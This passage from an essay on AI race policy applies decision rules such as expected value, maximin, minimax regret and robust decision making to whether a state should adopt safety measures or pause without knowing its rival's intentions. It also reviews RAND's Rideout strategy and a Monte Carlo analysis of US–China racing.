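These dates depend heavily on how far behind the follower is. Gan's follower does only as much of its own research as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow. Scott Alexander estimated on Astral Codex Ten that China had about 10%. If China put the same share of its computing power into research, it would fall between two of Gan's variants, in which an agreement lasts 2.5 months and 8 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for any agreement at the assumed cost of monitoring. Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls for a verified pause of five years, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or other ways to lengthen the window.

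The result also depends on Gan's assumption that a follower's breakout gives it a strategic advantage as soon as it passes the paused leader. Yet in the main scenario, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause would still reach the most advanced AI first. If the advantage came only from getting there first, the follower would have much less reason to cheat. On the other hand, the model assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms, and it leaves out the military secrets that inspections might expose.

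The agreement depends on the leader's threat to restart if it catches its rival cheating, and severe danger can make that threat less believable. The example uses milder risks than the scenario, in which racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than join the race, so the rival has no reason to fear being caught. Six months of safety research make the threat believable again. With the scenario's risks, the agreement can therefore hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

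Even with verification, a state still needs to know what its rival wants. Suppose the follower valued strategic control twice as much as Gan assumes, while the leader's values stayed the same. By Gan's formulas, deterring the follower would require a 50% chance of timely discovery instead of 32%. Even with the full 12-month window, the burden of the necessary monitoring would slightly outweigh the leader's gain from the agreement, so the leader would refuse to sign.

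## Choosing a policy when none is best against every rival

Suppose a safety policy again raises the safety of the state's system from 0.85 to 0.95, but now cuts the state's chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.38. Everything else is the same as in the three-rival example. The chance of winning falls by 24%, more than the 19% the state can accept against an adversarial rival. The table compares the policy with neglect, where the state goes without it.

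| | Cooperative rival | Self-destructive rival | Adversarial rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | 0.732 | 0.125 | −0.127 |
| **Neglect** | 0.605 | 0.115 | −0.088 |
| Gain from safety | 0.127 | 0.010 | −0.039 |

Neither option dominates. Manski (2026) observes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that almost everyone agrees on rejecting dominated options, and that the hard part is choosing among the rest. In *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, Manski reports that the statistician Thomas Ferguson thought situations with a single best rule were "rare and uninteresting". Decision theorists have proposed several rules for situations without one, but they disagree about which to use.

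### Expected value

The expected-value rule picks the option with the higher expected payoff, which is safety if

0.127q₁ + 0.010q₂ > 0.039q₃,

where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are again the probabilities of the three rivals. If the rival must be either cooperative or adversarial, safety wins unless the adversarial type is more than about 77% likely. If it must be either self-destructive or adversarial, the threshold drops to about 20%, because safety gains so little against a self-destructive rival. With all three possible, the mix matters. At 70% adversarial, 20% self-destructive and 10% cooperative, neglect is slightly better, although 70% is below the higher threshold.

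The usual justification for using expected value comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. As *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) explains, he showed that anyone whose choices satisfy a set of reasonable-looking axioms must act as though maximising expected utility. The economists Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg questioned whether people do or should follow those axioms. Expected value also has the practical advantage that it can allow for a policy that makes the rival more or less hostile. The other two rules discussed here can't do this because they use no probabilities.

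The rule misleads when a government treats a guess as a measurement. Manski calls this "incredible certitude" and recommends reporting the whole range that the evidence allows. A range is often enough to choose a policy. If intelligence agencies put the chance that the rival is adversarial rather than cooperative at 40% to 70%, safety is the better choice throughout. If they put it at 60% to 90%, the better choice changes within the range, but the possible mistakes are small, since safety gains 0.027 at 60% and loses 0.022 at 90%.

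The payoffs are guesses too. The 20% threshold depends on a gain of only 0.010, which disappears if the self-destructive rival's safety is 0.57 instead of 0.60.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin picks the option whose worst case is least bad. Here both worst cases involve the adversarial rival, and maximin picks neglect because its −0.088 is better than the alternative's −0.127. The statistician Abraham Wald thought the rule reasonable when the decision maker has no probabilities to work with. It also makes sense against an opponent who sees the choice and then picks the most harmful response, but a rival does not choose its type to harm the state.

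Savage called maximin "ultra-pessimistic" and complained that in some cases no amount of evidence could change the choice it produces. That is true here. A state using maximin would still choose neglect if it were 99% sure its rival was cooperative, giving up an expected gain of about 0.126. Maximin also does not minimise the risk of catastrophe, which against the adversary is 15% with neglect and about 11% with safety. It selects neglect only because the example treats subjugation as so much worse than a safe victory.

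Savage's alternative, minimax regret, picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the difference between what a state gets and the most it could have got against the same rival. Safety has a regret of 0.039 if the rival is adversarial and none otherwise, while neglect has a regret of 0.127 if the rival is cooperative. The rule therefore picks safety.

With only two options, this rule is equivalent to an expected-value calculation that gives equal probability to the rival against which safety gains most and the rival against which it loses most. That may be a fair starting point for a government that knows almost nothing about its rival, but it ignores any good evidence the government does have, such as evidence that the rival is 90% likely to be adversarial. The result also depends on how bad defeat would be. The rule would favour neglect if the adversary's W were above about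 2.4 instead of 1.5.

A stranger problem appears when the state gains another option, such as a crash programme that raises P to 0.90 but lowers the safety of its system to 0.70.

| | Cooperative rival | Self-destructive rival | Adversarial rival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | 0.732 | 0.125 | −0.127 | 0.144 |
| **Neglect** | 0.605 | 0.115 | −0.088 | 0.127 |
| **Crash programme** | 0.156 | 0.058 | 0.018 | 0.576 |

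Minimax regret rejects the crash programme, but it now prefers neglect to safety. The programme does a little better than either against the adversary, which increases the regret that safety could cause. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others. Manski replied in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) that minimax regret never selects a dominated option when its choice is unique, so this behaviour is not a good enough reason to dismiss it. The objection still has some force in politics, because an official could defeat a safety policy just by proposing a reckless alternative. Maximin does worse, since it would adopt the crash programme and accept a 30% risk of catastrophe if the state won.

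A government with poor evidence would do best to calculate expected value across the range of probabilities it considers credible, and to use regret to choose if the policy with the highest expected value changes within that range. In this example, both steps usually favour safety. Neither is as secure as dominance, so it is worth looking for a better option first.

### Cheaper and better-ordered safety

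The slower policy narrowly fails against the adversary. It would be dominant again if the state could carry it out while keeping P at 0.405 instead of 0.38. Buying more computing power for tests, or running the tests alongside training, might recover those 2.5 percentage points. The policy could also become dominant with the same delay and a P of 0.38, but it would have to cut the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 1.6%, instead of to 5%.

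Carrying out the policy in stages limits the loss from misjudging the rival. Suppose half of the delay brings half of the benefit, so that after one stage P is 0.44 and the system's safety is 0.90. The state then observes its rival's actions. If the rival appears cooperative, the state completes the policy and gets a payoff of 0.732. If the rival appears adversarial, the state stops and gets −0.098, only 0.01 below the payoff from neglect. This approach depends on the state learning something about its rival between stages, which a patient adversary can prevent.

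Ordering the safety measures well can let a state take the first stage without having to judge its rival. If the first half of the delay brings seven of the ten points of safety, stopping after one stage yields 0.704, 0.155 and −0.072 against the three rivals. Each payoff is higher than that of neglect against the same rival, so the first stage dominates neglect, and only the second requires a judgement about the rival. A state should therefore begin with the measures that add the most safety per month of delay.

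### Making safety conditional on the rival's conduct

If a state could identify its rival perfectly, no plan using these two options could beat choosing safety against the first two types and neglect against the adversary. But real monitoring makes mistakes. Suppose the rival is either cooperative or adversarial, and the state identifies each type correctly 80% of the time. Choosing safety only when the rival looks cooperative then yields 0.707 against a cooperative rival and −0.095 against an adversary.

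If the two types are equally likely, this conditional policy improves on unconditional safety by only 0.003, so even cheap monitoring may not be worth it. If an adversary is 77% likely, the improvement is about 0.018. Better information about a rival is most valuable to a government that is nearly indifferent between policies. A government that would choose safety anyway shouldn't delay it to wait for intelligence about its rival.

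Conditional policies can also change what the rival wants to do. Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard can resume racing. The shared knowledge preserves that threat, so the pact can work even when the leader could not credibly promise to pay its rival. When the rewards of winning are high, the pact avoids a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. Whether the United States could offer China such a deal may therefore depend on the size of the gap between them.

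### Spending a lead while it lasts

A state that is ahead can use some of its lead for safety without greatly reducing its chance of winning. Suppose the state expects to finish some number of months before its rival, but the actual gap varies around that number with a standard deviation of six months. The table shows how long a delay the state could accept against the adversary in the worked example if the delay raised its system's safety by the usual ten points.

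| Expected lead | P before the delay | Longest acceptable delay | Lead remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.4 months | None |
| 6 months | 0.84 | 3.2 months | 2.8 months |
| 12 months | 0.98 | 7.1 months | 4.9 months |

The leader should end its delay well before the lead is gone, because it is unsure how large the lead is, and it should keep checking its estimate. If a state that believed it was six months ahead learned that it had been only three months ahead, its limit on delay would drop from 3.2 months to 2.1. A rule that ends the delay when the lead reaches a stated minimum can adapt to such a change, unlike a fixed one-year pause.

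Governments would have to agree on which lead to measure. Astral Codex Ten divides the AI race into computing power, models and applications, and a country that is far ahead in computing power may not be as far ahead in applications such as manufacturing or weapons.

The Institute for Law & AI argues that the United States and China should race less if they are nearly even. Close rivals have the most to gain from slowing down together, because each is otherwise most tempted to neglect safety to get ahead. This is consistent with the table, which concerns a state that slows down alone. Such a state can delay the least without falling behind when it has no lead.

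### Testing policies across many futures

All the calculations so far change one or two assumptions at a time. Robust decision making changes many at once and looks for policies that do acceptably well across the resulting cases, instead of the best policy for a single forecast. The method grew out of arguments at RAND in the 1980s about combat simulations. When Britain sent its fleet to the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying they used simulations for insight, not prediction, and the sceptics wondered what that insight was worth. Robust decision making uses models to find where a plan would fail, which doesn't require an accurate forecast.

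*A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* describes the steps. Analysts propose a strategy, run it through many possible futures, find the group of futures in which it does badly, and weigh the trade-offs of protecting against them. They then revise the strategy and start again. RAND uses the method in planning for water, energy and coastal protection, where people disagree about what an action would cause and how likely different outcomes are. In an early application to climate policy, analysts compared carbon taxes, technology subsidies, both and neither across 1,611 futures, and found that using both was robust. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes similar work on AI governance, with policies that adapt as events unfold and thousands of scenarios.

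The payoff formula allows a small version of this exercise. When a policy raises the safety of the state's system from 0.85 to 0.95, the largest acceptable proportional fall in P simplifies to

0.10 / [(0.95 − r) + rW/(1 + C)].

Let the safety of the rival's system, r, be 0.60, 0.85 or 0.95; let W be 0.2, 1 or 1.5; and let C be 1, 2 or 5. These values give 27 possible futures.

| Fall in P caused by the policy | Futures in which safety beats neglect |
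|---|---|
| 10% | 27 of 27 |
| 15% | 24 |
| 24% | 15 |
| 40% | 9 |

The costlier policy fails in 12 futures, including all six in which the rival is careless (r = 0.60) and W is at least 1. In the other six, the rival is more careful, but defeat is very bad compared with a catastrophe (either C is 1 and W is at least 1, or C is 2 and W is 1.5). The policy never fails when W is 0.2. A government considering this policy should therefore worry most about a careless rival.

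In this exercise, limiting the fall in P to 15% instead of 24% would help most, turning nine of the failures into successes. Keeping W from exceeding 1 would do so for only two.

Counting the futures in which a policy does well is a crude test, because the analyst chooses which futures to include. Adding more friendly rivals to the grid would make the policy look better without any new evidence. Knowing which futures the policy fails in is more informative than knowing how many, because a critic can then ask whether those futures are likely.

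### Riding out the transition

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy of this kind for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They recommend that the country make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep options open for later leaders. They took inspiration from the developments that stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry.

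This sort of resilience lowers W in the payoff formula because a state that can protect itself loses less if its rival finishes first. Suppose it lowers the adversary's W from 1.5 to 1. The state's payoff against the adversary then rises from −0.088 to 0.125 with neglect and from −0.127 to 0.137 with the costlier safety policy, so safety is now better against all three rivals. Resilience and safety are therefore complements, and a state that plans to slow down has more reason to prepare for its rival finishing first.

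Resilience is not dominant if it costs anything, since it brings little benefit against a cooperative rival, but it can still be worthwhile. If the programme cost 0.02, a state that otherwise chose neglect would gain overall as long as its rival was at least 9% likely to be an adversary.

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller explains why such measures suit a government that can't read its rival. They don't depend on threats or promises about future behaviour, and most of them give a state little new power to attack, so they need not alarm anyone. However, the state pays most of the cost in advance. Duplicated facilities and tighter security also reduce efficiency, and private companies may resist them. The measures can also conflict with reassurance, because a state can't make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to prove its good intentions.

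*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review, reports that Frelinger and Mueller describe Rideout as "relatively low-cost" while proposing two new government bodies, one to respond to AI threats and another to gather intelligence on them. The review warns that this could burden innovation during a close race. By the formula, Rideout could still be worthwhile. With W at 1, losing five percentage points of P to the adversary would lower a careless state's payoff by about 0.04, compared with the 0.21 it gained from resilience.

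Very fast progress would be a more serious problem, because if AI can rapidly improve itself, a state that survives the transition with its infrastructure intact may still be helpless against the winner. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that an enormous first-mover advantage destroys the logic of nuclear stalemate and gives each side a reason to deploy an unsafe system first. Resilience would then not lower W in the futures where W is highest.

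The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr expects a slower transition. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that superintelligence will emerge unevenly through many small steps, with no single moment at which one country could impose its will on the others. Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, combines promises not to attack a rival's AI programme, better intelligence gathering, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and resilience throughout society. It covers more futures than Rideout because it also includes work on alignment and control, whereas protecting data centres does not stop a state's own system from causing a catastrophe. However, Mazarr's claim that no country will suddenly become dominant is a forecast, and a policy that depends on it is robust only across futures in which the transition is slow.

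Some measures may be worth taking under any of these forecasts. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compare six broad strategies and end with several "no-regret" steps that any of them could start with. A step with no regret in the technical sense would be dominant, so the label needs as much scrutiny as any other claim of dominance.

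### Cooperation or racing

In *Panda vs. Eagle*, Brakel (2024), the policy director of the Future of Life Institute, argues that cooperating with China serves American interests better than racing it. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* had urged the United States to step up its efforts to beat China to artificial general intelligence. Brakel replies that nobody knows how to control such a system, so the race may have no winner. Like Katzke and Futerman, he also warns that the race could provoke an attack by China or Russia.

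Both objections apply whatever China intends, but they don't show that cooperation is always best. If China built an uncontrollable system anyway, American restraint would not prevent the catastrophe. Brakel accepts this, calling cooperation "foolish if China will race ahead regardless", so he adds evidence that it might not. In 2024 Chinese universities backed a new AI safety network, Xi Jinping praised the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who had warned about reckless development, and Xi raised AI risks at a meeting of the party's Central Committee. Brakel also names influential Chinese opponents of restraint. His broader argument therefore depends on how China responds, but the first steps he proposed, technical meetings on benchmarks and evaluations, would have done the US little harm if China had raced ahead anyway.

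A Monte Carlo analysis published the same year, which averaged results over many random draws of the uncertain quantities, favoured an American race against China over leaving the field to China. Outcomes were scored on a scale where extinction was 0 and a successful international AI project was 1.

| Who builds transformative AI | Average risk of existential catastrophe | Average value if no catastrophe |
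|---|---|---|
| United States, after a race | 10% | 0.95 |
| China, after a race | 20% | 0.80 |
| China, without an American race | 15% | 0.85 |
| An international project | 2% | 1 |

Racing scored 0.754 on average and not racing 0.722. Trying to set up an international project scored 0.748 with a 10% chance of success and 0.774 with a 20% chance. Interpolating between those two scores puts the break-even point with racing at about 12%, so the analysis is weaker evidence against Brakel's position than its headline suggests.

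Racing's lead is also narrow enough for modest changes to reverse it. The analysis leaves out war, and a 4.3% chance that the race led to a war as bad as extinction would erase the difference. Its author privately put the risk from an American system built in a race at about 55%, not 10%. Later discussion of the model produced estimates of 60% with a race and 45% without one, which give racing a score of about 0.35 and not racing about 0.47. Other changes favour racing. Someone who valued a Chinese victory at 0.50 after a race and 0.55 without one would score racing at about 0.64 and not racing at 0.47.

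Critics also questioned the model's structure. It draws the two countries' finishing dates independently from very wide ranges, so an American lead of one year hardly matters. The results imply that the United States wins only about 53% of the time. The model assumes that American restraint would delay China by four years and make it slightly more careful, but it does not let the two governments respond to each other's moves. It also compares racing with giving up, even though the United States could slow down and still expect to win.

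The analysis also omits the conditional policy of seeking an international project and racing if China refuses. By its own figures, the project is worth 0.98 after allowing for its risk, and racing is worth 0.754. If seeking the project caused no delay, even a 1% chance of agreement would make it better than racing immediately. If it caused some delay, it would still be worthwhile as long as the chance of agreement made up for the lost speed, which is a much easier test to meet than the one used in the analysis.

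### A checklist for dominance claims

These questions help to judge someone else's claim that a policy is best whatever a rival intends.

1. **What exactly is the policy, and what would the state do otherwise?** Evidence that testing is cheap does not support a pause.
2. **Is the state better off than it would have been, or only better off than its rival?** *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that an arms race can leave both sides worse off even if one gains relative power.
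3. **Which rivals are missing?** Try one that is both hostile and careless, and one that behaves well until it can exploit restraint.
4. **How much does the policy reduce the chance of winning?** If the answer is "not at all", ask for evidence. If it is a number, compare it with the limit for the most demanding rival.
5. **Could the policy change the rival's behaviour?** If so, a comparison that holds the rival's behaviour fixed is not enough.
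6. **Does the benefit come from safety or from capability?** An argument that a state needs powerful AI for its defence does not show that it needs safer AI.
7. **What would make the claim false?** A careful advocate can name the value of W, C or the speed cost at which the policy stops being best.
8. **Has "best against every rival" turned into "best on average"?** The second claim may be right, but it needs probabilities and the first does not.
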